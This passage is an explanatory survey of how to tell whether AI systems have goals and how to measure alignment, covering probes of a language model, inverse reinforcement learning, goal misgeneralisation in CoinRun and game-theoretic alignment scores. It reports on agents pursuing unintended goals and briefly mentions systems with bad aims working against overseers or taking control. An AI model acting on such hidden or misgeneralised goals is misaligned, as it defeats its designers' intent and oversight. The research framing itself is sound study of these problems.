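A mouse that switches to the left in both new conditions is responding to where the cheese is and to what its own steps do. It needs a chance to learn about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it on the board repeatedly under the new conditions and observing its behaviour once it has finished learning. If the experimenter moved the cheese in only one round, a mouse that learned from earlier rounds couldn't have known about the move, so its failure to adapt would not show whether it responds to the cheese's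 location.

Kenton and colleagues' criterion is easier to meet than the devaluation test. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* describes two ways in which a system can learn from reward. A model-free learner stores a value for each action it has tried, such as 0.7 for going right and 0.3 for going left. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how much each result is worth, then calculates the actions' values from these. If cheese moves from the right to the left, a model-based mouse that learns this can recalculate and go left on its next turn. A model-free mouse keeps going right until repeated failures have lowered the stored value of that action enough. Both adapt eventually, so both can count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' criterion. In a devaluation test, which allows no practice, only the model-based mouse would change course.

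### The thermostat and the people who designed it

The thermostat meets the desire criterion better than one might expect. Its dial position represents a temperature, and turning the dial from 20 degrees to 17 changes when the heating comes on. But if the people in the room stop liking 20 degrees, the thermostat behaves the same way until someone turns the dial.

A thermostat does badly on the belief criterion because nothing in it represents what the boiler does. Even with the boiler disconnected, it keeps closing its switch when the room is cold, whereas a rat presses a lever less once pressing makes no difference.

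The thermostat's designers pass both tests. If they had known that the device would control a cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way round, and if their customers had liked much colder rooms, they would have put different numbers on the dial. This is why Kenton and colleagues generally count a thermostat or a trained policy as an agent only in combination with the process that made it. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, though they admit that having to consider that process may seem inconvenient.

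This is close to Alexander's view that the goal belongs to the makers, but a training process can be directed at something other than what its makers want. The government department wants terrorists dead. A training process that rewards hits on blue objects would produce a different robot if lasers stopped working on blue things, but the same robot if the terrorists changed their uniforms. The process is therefore directed at hitting blue objects.

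Including the creation process also has the drawback of counting a knee reflex and evolution together as an agent. A person's knee jerks when a doctor taps it, and evolution would presumably have produced a different reflex if jerking had affected our ancestors differently. Treating the two as an agent may help explain why the reflex exists, but it doesn't mean the leg is trying to do anything. To predict what a finished system will do when its surroundings change, it is more useful to know that the system itself doesn't adapt.

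### Goals that combine with each other and with knowledge

Abel and Ho explain why a goal inside a system should make its behaviour more flexible. They describe goals as representations with two properties. First, goals control rational behaviour, unlike desires that a person never acts on and habits that may no longer make sense. Second, goals combine with other goals and with knowledge about the world. Somebody who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will still go on practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually. If they learn that regular stretching prevents injuries, they will add it to their routine, although stretching is not part of either goal.

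Combining goals is different from combining the behaviours they produce. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with a large cheese ahead of it and a small cheese on each side, one blue and one pink. A rat that wants the large and blue cheeses curves towards the blue one on its way to the large one, and a rat that wants the large and pink cheeses curves the other way. Averaging the two paths gives a straight line to the large cheese that misses both small ones. A rat that wanted all three would have to work out a new route. The heater and air conditioner that run all day in the same room have a similar problem, since each does what it would do alone and neither represents both targets.

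The devaluation test detects the ability to combine goals with knowledge, which Abel and Ho call perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. The robot's lack of this ability is a clearer reason for Alexander's verdict than its failure to guard its own program. Teaching the robot about projectors changes nothing because its shooting doesn't depend on a representation of an outcome that the new fact could combine with.

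Abel and Ho don't offer the two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal, and treating them that way would exclude a great deal. They also point out that different representations can stand for much the same goal. Eating out less and cooking at home more lead to similar behaviour, but the second is easier to plan with, because one can start from a single dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid. It would be wrong to conclude that a person had no goal of eating out less because they represented it only as cooking at home more.

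### Looking inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for such representations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text version of a grid showing the walls, the model's position and the goal square, and asked for one move at a time. They made 300 grids, from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each.

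They first tested whether the model's behaviour depended on irrelevant features of the grids. They rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes the shortest route longer, and none significantly affected the model's performance, so the model seemed to be responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

Keys affected the model more. When a key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time, so it could handle an instrumental goal. But it also picked up useless keys. It did so in 17% of runs in one set of grids, and in 67.3% of runs in another set, where two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. In that second set it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned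 to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always suppress this association. If so, the detours were somewhat like the rat's leftover presses.

The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input. They recorded activations just before the model began to reason about its next move, then trained a probe to say what was in any given square. The best kind of probe correctly identified roughly 70% to 76% of squares. It identified the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its single most likely square for the goal, or for the model's own position, was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. The walls were less clear, so the model seemed to hold a rough map that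 showed mainly the goal and its own position.

This map might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the map the probe recovered. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were right on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement must be coincidence, though. When the goal lies diagonally across open squares, two of the four moves are optimal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid would often be optimal even on a very inaccurate map.

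They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from a single set of activations, all at once so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. The best decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a weak comparison, since routes often continue in one direction for several steps. For sequences of five moves or more, activations from before reasoning gave better predictions than those from after it. The map also became harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seemed to replace broad information about the route with more precise information about the next move.

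These results show that the model's activations contain this information, which is unsurprising because the prompt had just given the goal's location. The internal view also requires the representation to steer behaviour. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. If those activations were steering the model, its moves should have changed to suit the other grid. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model answered. They call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether the representations steer the model's moves.

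Such tests can succeed. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello contained a representation of the board that did affect its predictions. That representation was of the state of a game, not of an outcome to aim for. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention tests like these to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one.

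### Objections to looking for goals with probes

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, partly because different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue cheese by completely different internal means. A probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in one network may therefore fail to detect it in another.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights (its fixed settings) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network. That conclusion is too strong for this experiment, because many different weights can do the same job. When Arghal and colleagues probed one model's activations while it worked on its task, they did find information about the goal. Learning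 to sort data points is also a rather weak example of having a goal.

Their argument about the outside world is more persuasive. Suppose a mouse learns to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. A perfect probe of its brain would find "yellow" and nothing about cheese. If the mouse's goal is nevertheless cheese, the reason is the surroundings in which it learned, which no such probe can reveal. A probe of Alexander's robot would likewise find a threshold for blue and nothing about terrorists.

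Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task, whichever goal they were pursuing. They take this as evidence that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A defender of the internal view could accept a record of progress as the guiding state, since progress is always towards something. But the view would then no longer require a representation of the outcome, which makes it harder to say what a researcher should look for.

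Arghal and colleagues could train their probes because they already knew where the goal square was in every grid. Someone who suspects that a system has an unknown goal has no such labels, which also makes the method hard to apply in practice.

### A go player that never looks ahead

AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even without search. Under Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the training process that produced the network is an agent, but the frozen network generally isn't. This can seem odd, since the frozen network can beat human players.

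Suppose the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. A program that searched ahead and scored final positions by the new rule would play differently, at least near the end of the game, when its search could reach those positions. The frozen network would keep surrounding territory and lose to a beginner, much as a rat may keep pressing a lever for food that makes it ill. But unlike the rat's habit, which covers one lever, the network's training lets it respond well to countless positions it has never seen. As long as the rules stay the same, an opponent can best predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win.

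Even without a search program, the network might still be searching, because training could produce something like planning within its many layers. Arghal and colleagues cite studies in which language models had selected later words before writing the earlier ones, and others that found planning in different kinds of network. Experiments would be needed to determine whether a particular go network does this.

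In an intermediate design, a network estimates the chance of winning from any position, and a line of code picks the move that leads to the highest estimate. If the rules were reversed, this program would at first fail just as the policy network does. But a programmer could redirect it by changing one word so that it picked the lowest estimate, much as someone redirects a thermostat by turning its dial. The program would immediately start to avoid territory, though it would play far from perfectly because its estimates are based on both sides trying to win under the old rules. The policy network may have no comparable setting, in which case somebody would have to retrain it.

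## Which goal a system has, and what behaviour cannot settle

A thermostat may leave the heating off in a cold room because a hot lamp is warming its sensor. It might be trying to keep the room at 20 degrees and wrongly taking the room to be warm, or it might only be trying to keep its sensor at 20 degrees. In ordinary use the sensor is as warm as the room, so both goals predict the same behaviour.

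*Math for AI safety* points out that the same behaviour can fit many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. In its example, a delivery drone might leave a pizza on a highway because its map labels the highway as the customer's address. Someone who saw only the delivery could equally suppose that the map was accurate and the drone's goal was to leave pizza in traffic. Much of the work on inferring goals therefore assumes that the system understands its surroundings and tries to infer only its goal.

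### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes this approach. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. Usually many would, a problem they called degeneracy.

Suppose a mouse lives in a corridor of three squares, and the right-hand square has cheese that never runs out. On each move the mouse can step left, step right or stay. It always steps right until it reaches the cheese, then stays there. Let a, b and c be the rewards for a move that ends in the left, middle and right squares, and suppose a reward one move later counts for nine tenths as much.

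Staying with the cheese is worth c + 0.9c + 0.81c and so on, which adds up to 10c. If the mouse stepped to the middle and came straight back, it would get b instead of c once, so staying is optimal only if b is no larger than c. From the left-hand square, going right is worth b + 9c, while waiting there for one move first is worth a + 0.9(b + 9c). The mouse's policy is therefore optimal whenever

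b ≤ c and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c

Many different rewards meet both conditions.

| Left (a) | Middle (b) | Right (c) | What the mouse would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | the cheese |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | the cheese and, less strongly, the middle square |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | to stay out of the left-hand square |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

In any finite environment, a reward function makes a policy optimal if and only if it satisfies a list of inequalities like these. A constant reward always satisfies them because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards in the corridor must lie between 0 and 1, this method selects the top row. That is a sensible choice, but the mouse's behaviour is also consistent with the other rows.

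Some reward functions look very different and still amount to the same goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and reward changes in potential without altering the optimal policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write this as

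R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the system takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′, and γ is the discount, which is 0.9 in the corridor. The potential the system gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on the next move. Over a long run, only the starting state's potential is left, so every policy's total changes by the same amount.

Suppose the cheese is worth 1, the middle square has a potential of 10 and the other squares have a potential of 0. The mouse now gets 9 for stepping from the left-hand square into the middle, and −9 for stepping from the middle to the cheese. Going on to the cheese is still the better plan, although these rewards look like those of a mouse that loves the middle square. Each move spent waiting in the middle earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so waiting there forever is worth −10, while going to the cheese and staying there is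 worth −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

### What experiments can add

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity about rewards that never affects optimal behaviour from ambiguity that experiments can resolve. Rescaling the rewards, like rescaling utilities, makes no difference to what an optimal system does in any environment. But an experimenter can tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that only dislikes the left-hand square by making the sole route to the cheese run through that square, since the two mice would then act differently.

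Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who could build any environment would need only a few experiments. The experimenter first finds the squares that the system values most and least by letting it choose between pairs of squares in a knockout tournament. For each remaining square, the system then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst squares. If the mouse is indifferent between staying in the middle and an even chance of the cheese or the left-hand square, the middle's value is halfway between theirs. Each experiment halves the range of possible values, so seven experiments narrow it to less than a hundredth of the scale. The same seven can test all the remaining squares at once.

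Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried over a thousand ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best typically misjudged some square by more than 5. It worked better to choose a series of mazes that would rule out as many reward functions as possible.

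No series of experiments can rule out that a system is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent system could behave in any way. The method also assumes that the system behaves optimally in each new environment. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language model agents meet assumptions like this, and simple systems often don't either. For example, if a mouse always steps right, an experimenter who assumed this was optimal would conclude that the mouse wanted something on the right, wherever the cheese was.

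### When the system may not be rational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a system's preferences without assuming the system is rational. They describe a system as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese could then be any of the following.

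| Reward for getting the cheese | Planner |
|---|---|
| +1 | takes the step with the highest reward |
| −1 | takes the step with the lowest reward |
| 0 | steps towards the cheese whatever the rewards are |

Their argument runs as follows.

1. The most that an observer can learn from behaviour is the system's complete policy.
2. The policy results from a planner and a reward function, and the observer sees neither.
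3. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. A planner that ignores rewards and always outputs that policy would do.
4. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function.
5. Preferring the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest program can produce, doesn't solve this. Given any policy, a short program can construct a rational pursuer of a reward for following it, an anti-rational pursuer of the negative of that reward, and a system with no preferences. All three are close to the simplest possible explanation.
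6. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any reasonable explanation gives another that is about equally simple.
7. A reasonable explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the three in step 5, because it has to specify how people's biases work.
8. The observer therefore needs further assumptions, which can't come from observation alone.

Steps 5 and 6 depend on the programming language, but they hold in any language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Step 7 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable account of people's preferences would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about which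 choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so the policy can't contain everything that goes into these judgements.

Step 7 has little force for a mouse or a thermostat. For the mouse, "it wants cheese and takes the best step" is about as short as an explanation can be. But Step 6 applies to simple systems as much as to people, because "it hates cheese and takes the worst step" is just as short.

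### Aligned or opposed

Suppose a family wants the cheese cleared off the kitchen floor, and a mouse clears it. If the mouse wants the cheese, its goal is aligned with theirs, because both get what they want when the mouse takes it. If the mouse hates getting the cheese and always takes the step that is worst by its own preferences, its goal is opposed to theirs. If it has no preferences, it has no goal to compare with theirs. The mouse behaves the same way in all three cases, so the family could not work out which case they had, even from a complete record of its behaviour.

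People have little reason to care which goal a system has as long as its policy stays the same. The goal would matter if somebody improved the planner, because a mouse that hates cheese would leave it on the floor once it began to choose well.

It also matters when a machine infers people's wishes in order to serve them. Suppose a helper must bring someone either cheese or nothing, and knows only that cheese is worth either +1 or −1 to that person and nothing is worth 0. The person loses 1 point if the helper guesses wrong. Tossing a coin loses half a point on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that any strategy chosen without knowledge of the reward will, under some reward function, fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

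One reply is to assume that systems are rational, as anyone who takes Dennett's intentional stance already does. This assumption rules out the cheese-hating mouse, but Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that the mouse's behaviour alone does not. Perfect rationality is also too much to assume of people, because it would imply that anyone who loses a winnable chess game wanted to lose.

Inverse reinforcement learning often makes a weaker assumption, that better actions are more likely and mistakes are random. Under this assumption, a mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five must like cheese. The assumption works badly when mistakes are systematic. If a mouse turns left out of habit, the observer will infer that it likes something on the left. Other researchers model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer these along with the preferences.

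One could also try to infer a system's goals from its history, for example by treating human biases as good uses of limited thinking in the conditions in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they don't. Training history alone can't rule out a cheese-hating mouse either, because that mouse collects just as much cheese as the ordinary one, so a process that rewards only behaviour would reward them equally. Evidence from inside the system might distinguish them.

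Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of knowing preferences. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, which they take as evidence that people share assumptions beyond a liking for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that the rest could be inferred from a small set of them and enough data.

### Predicting choices in new conditions

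An observer who knows that a system is rational and what it wants may still be unable to predict its choices, because they also depend on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a system that maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world. They assume that this model is right about the effects of the system's actions in the conditions where the observer has watched it.

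In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and the observer has complete data on both. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI chooses B. Doctors then give everyone a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of patients had before.

Only those 40% provide evidence about how the treatments work at that level. Half of them recovered with A, which is 20% of all patients, and all of them recovered with B. Nobody has seen the other 60% at that blood pressure, so each treatment might work for all of them or for none. A's success rate under the new conditions could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and B's anywhere from 40% to 100%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the data. In one, A would work for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The observer can't tell which model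 the AI has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

More relevant data can settle the matter. Suppose 90% of patients already had that blood pressure. With B, 80% of all patients had it and recovered, compared with 20% with A. B would then work for at least 80% of patients under the new conditions and A for at most 30%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that, when a change fixes some variable at a known value, no method can rule out more choices than this kind of calculation without further assumptions. Watching the system in several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, without learning what, the observer can't rule out any choice.

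They also consider an AI that has replaced the recorded idea of health with its own. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the observer again cannot rule out any choice. But suppose patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's measure at least 90% of the time. In the original example, the AI might then rate B up to 64 percentage points worse than A, compared with 40 if it used the official measure.

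These limits apply only when the observer can neither inspect the system's world model nor look up its whole policy. An observer can look up a thermostat's whole policy, so the limits don't apply to thermostats.

### The coin at the end of the level

Training can leave a system's goal as ambiguous as observation does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early demonstration of this, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so a player whose goal was the coin would have done as well as one whose goal was to reach the end.

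The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new conditions but used them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck or died would have shown a failure of capability.

They also tested this distinction in a gridworld, using Orseau and colleagues' method for comparing devices with agents. A policy that kept going to the goal's old location counted as an agent with probability 0.9999, while the probability was 0.07 for a policy that behaved randomly when it started from a new position.

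The CoinRun agent's behaviour still did not show whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, a second network that guides the agent's learning by learning to estimate future rewards, had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

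In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers had wanted the agent to find lines.

A third agent was rewarded for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect every key, though half of them were useless. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in 2026 also went after useless keys, so this kind of error isn't confined to small game-playing networks.

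More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Variation helped less in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region in the top-right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Like Amin and Singh's experiments, varied training works because it includes situations in which different goals call for different behaviour. But designers have to think of a wrong goal before they can include situations that rule it out.

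*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports success with an agent that was rewarded only in levels where the coin was at the end. It then kept learning in the test levels, without any information about rewards there, and correctly went for the coin. The agent could learn from those levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one it should pursue. The learning algorithm must have favoured the coin for some other reason, so its success depended on an assumption that happened to match what the designers wanted.

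## What it means for two goals to be aligned, opposed or orthogonal

The designers of the CoinRun experiment wanted the agent to reach the coin, so an agent that ran to the wall clearly had the wrong goal. Outside games, people often want different things from the same system, and one person may ask for something they don't really want. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) treats alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align, and with what.

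### Whose interests, and which ones

Jha and colleagues find that researchers mean different things by "aligned". Some call a system aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend. Others ask whether it has good effects on society once people use it. Those who worry about very powerful future systems ask whether such a system would pursue a goal that leads it to take control from people. These standards can conflict. A recommender that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, may still make its users more polarised. Reducing a language model's false statements makes it more useful and spreads less misinformation, but it could also make a model with bad aims better at working against its overseers.

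LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. A system can serve its owner perfectly while harming other people it affects. LaCroix also holds that an AI system has no values of its own, because people program its objectives, and that misalignment arises because nobody can specify an objective completely. The CoinRun agent doesn't quite fit this account, because training gave it a goal that its designers had not programmed.

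Even one person's instructions, preferences and welfare can differ from one another. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several standards that a system could follow. For example, suppose somebody comes home to a cold room and sets the thermostat to 26 degrees, wrongly believing that a higher setting heats the room faster. They actually want 21 degrees as soon as possible.

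| Standard | What it means | Target in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells the system to do | 26 |
| Intentions | What the person means it to do | 21 |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | 26, if they do this every evening |
| Informed preferences | What they would want if they were rational and informed | 19, if the heating bill would change their mind |
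| Interests | What is good for them | 18, if they would sleep better in a cooler room |
| Values | What moral beliefs and principles call for | 17, if they think they ought to burn less fuel |

Each standard has drawbacks. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people actually face, and Gabriel considers them a very weak guide to happiness or autonomy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a link without benefiting from it, and raises the question of whether developers should also consider people other than the user. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of a person's values, not as the target of alignment. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) favours values, as Gabriel does, but notes that somebody must still decide which values to use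 and who chooses them.

Most of the measures below start from a utility function for the person without specifying which of these standards it represents. The same thermostat could therefore be aligned with someone's instructions but opposed to their interests.

### Trying to help, and favouring the same outcomes

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. His definition concerns motive, so it allows for mistakes. An assistant is still aligned if it buys apples because it wrongly thinks the operator prefers them to oranges. Learning more about the operator would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. It should still try to find out what the operator wants, for example by asking when the choice matters enough to justify an interruption.

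Rohin Shah liked this definition because it separates getting a system to try to help from making it good at helping. He thought a system with the right motive could still make mistakes but would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Wei Dai objected that, under this definition, some urgent problems count as "competence" rather than "alignment". One of his examples was helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation.

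Christiano remarked that it may not be meaningful to ask whether a system with very low capabilities is aligned with its operator, for example if it can't recognise the operator or communicate with them. This seems to apply to the gridworld mouse and the thermostat, since nothing inside them represents a person. He also admitted that "trying" is hard to define for an AI. He thought it would be a mistake to equate a system's motive with whatever its training rewarded, because evolution favoured reproduction, yet people don't generally aim to reproduce as much as possible.

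A simple system's utility function can favour the same outcomes as a person's even if the system has no motive to help. A thermostat set to 20 degrees fits a person who wants 20 degrees, but it won't adjust if they come to prefer 17. The assistant who buys apples has the right motive but is aiming at an outcome the operator doesn't want.

### Between perfect agreement and perfect conflict

In game theory, two players' goals are fully aligned in a common-payoff game, where both get the same payoff in every outcome. They are fully opposed in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what the other loses. *CORE* (2025), which studies interactions between language models, adds neutral games, in which the players have "unaligned or orthogonal" utility functions and don't explicitly cooperate or compete.

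Correlation is a natural first measure for goals between the extremes. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) defines the alignment of two objectives as their correlation over a stated set of situations with stated probabilities.

correlation = average of [(person's utility − its mean) × (system's utility − its mean)] / (product of the two standard deviations)

The measure is 1 in a common-payoff game and −1 in a constant-sum game, as long as the payoffs vary. It doesn't change if one party's utilities are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added to them.

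Suppose a family cares only about whether its lunch is safe, and a mouse cares only about whether it gets cheese. There are four equally likely outcomes.

| Outcome | Family's utility | Mouse's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lunch safe, mouse gets cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Lunch safe, mouse gets none | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3. Lunch lost, mouse gets cheese | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4. Lunch lost, mouse gets none | −1 | −1 | 1 |

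Both utilities have a mean of 0 and the products add up to 0, so the correlation is 0 and the goals are orthogonal.

Now suppose there is cheese on the floor that will attract ants to the lunch unless the mouse eats it. Only outcomes 1 and 4 are available, and the correlation over these is 1. If instead the only cheese in the kitchen is in the lunch, only outcomes 2 and 3 are available, and the correlation is −1. The family and the mouse still want what they wanted before, but their goals, which were orthogonal, are aligned in the first case and opposed in the second.

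Whether two goals are orthogonal therefore depends on the options available and the probabilities of the outcomes. If outcomes 1 and 4 each have a probability of 0.4 and the other two each have 0.1, the correlation is 0.6. This use of "orthogonal" is separate from the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal.

If the family locks its lunch in a cupboard, only outcomes 1 and 2 are available. The family's utility never varies, so the formula divides by zero. *The Axiom of Consent* says that constant objectives need a measure based on distance instead. In ordinary terms the goals are still orthogonal, because nothing the mouse does affects the family. This kind of orthogonality is much safer than a correlation of 0 over all four outcomes, where the mouse can get its cheese and the family may lose its lunch.

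### How one player's choices affect another

The AI researcher Alex Turner asked how to measure alignment between the players in any table of payoffs. He expected a good measure to allow one player to be aligned with another who isn't aligned in return. Vanessa Kosoy answered with a formula that compares what player B does for player A with what B could have done.

alignment of B with A = (A's expected payoff − the lowest B could have given A) / (the highest B could have given A − the lowest)

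The calculation holds A's strategy fixed. In the kitchen with the ants, the mouse eats the cheese and scores 1 with the family. In the kitchen where the only cheese is in the lunch, it scores 0. If all four outcomes are available and the mouse chooses at random between the two that give it cheese, it scores 0.5.

Alignment can be one-sided, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose A cooperates and B defects. B's alignment score is 0, because cooperating would have given A 3 instead of 0. A's is 1, because defecting would have given B 1 instead of 5. The correlation between their payoffs is about −0.69 if the four outcomes are equally likely, but it can't capture this difference because correlation is the same in both directions.

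One commenter objected that Kosoy's formula rates what a player does on one occasion, while people want an aligned system to tend to suit them in many situations. For example, a heater whose switch is stuck on would score 1 on a freezing night and 0 in a heatwave. The formula doesn't use B's payoffs, so it works even for a system with no goal. We can infer something about B's goal from the score only if we assume that B does what is best for B. Turner accepted the formula as an answer to his question about the effects of a player's choices, but thought there might be other useful notions of alignment.

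If a player can't affect the other's payoff, like the mouse when the lunch is in the cupboard, the formula gives 0/0. Turner suggested calling this player trivially aligned. Kosoy preferred to leave the score undefined, because one could just as well call the player fully opposed.

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, say that such measures should give the right results for common-payoff and constant-sum games, and should behave consistently when somebody rescales the payoffs. They also distinguish measures that depend only on the game, like their own, from measures that depend on how people play it, like Kosoy's.

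alignment = (highest total payoff available) − (total if each player could get their own best outcome at once)

This score is 0 for a common-payoff game and negative when the players can't all have what they most want. The prisoner's dilemma above scores 6 − 10 = −4. The kitchen where the only cheese is in the lunch scores 0 − 2 = −2. The kitchen with all four outcomes scores 2 − 2 = 0, like a common-payoff game, because outcome 1 is best for both the family and the mouse. But the mouse is equally happy with outcome 3, so a score of 0 means only that full agreement is possible. The size of the score also depends on the units, since multiplying everyone's payoffs by 10 turns −2 into −20. Stavrianos and Turner acknowledge that adding an implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as winning the lottery, can change the result drastically, and they don't claim to have found the one true measure.

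### Separating alignment from ability

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood study situations in which several people each have a machine acting for them. They want to measure how well a machine's preferences match its owner's separately from how well the machine pursues its own preferences.

1. Shift each utility function so that its average over the outcomes is 0.
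2. Divide it by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.
3. Take the distance between the two results, halve it and subtract it from 1.

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0. For the family and the mouse, the first two steps give the vectors (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). These vectors are √2 apart, so the alignment is 1 − √2/2 ≈ 0.29. Orthogonal goals score 0.29 rather than 0.5 because the scale is based on distance, not correlation.

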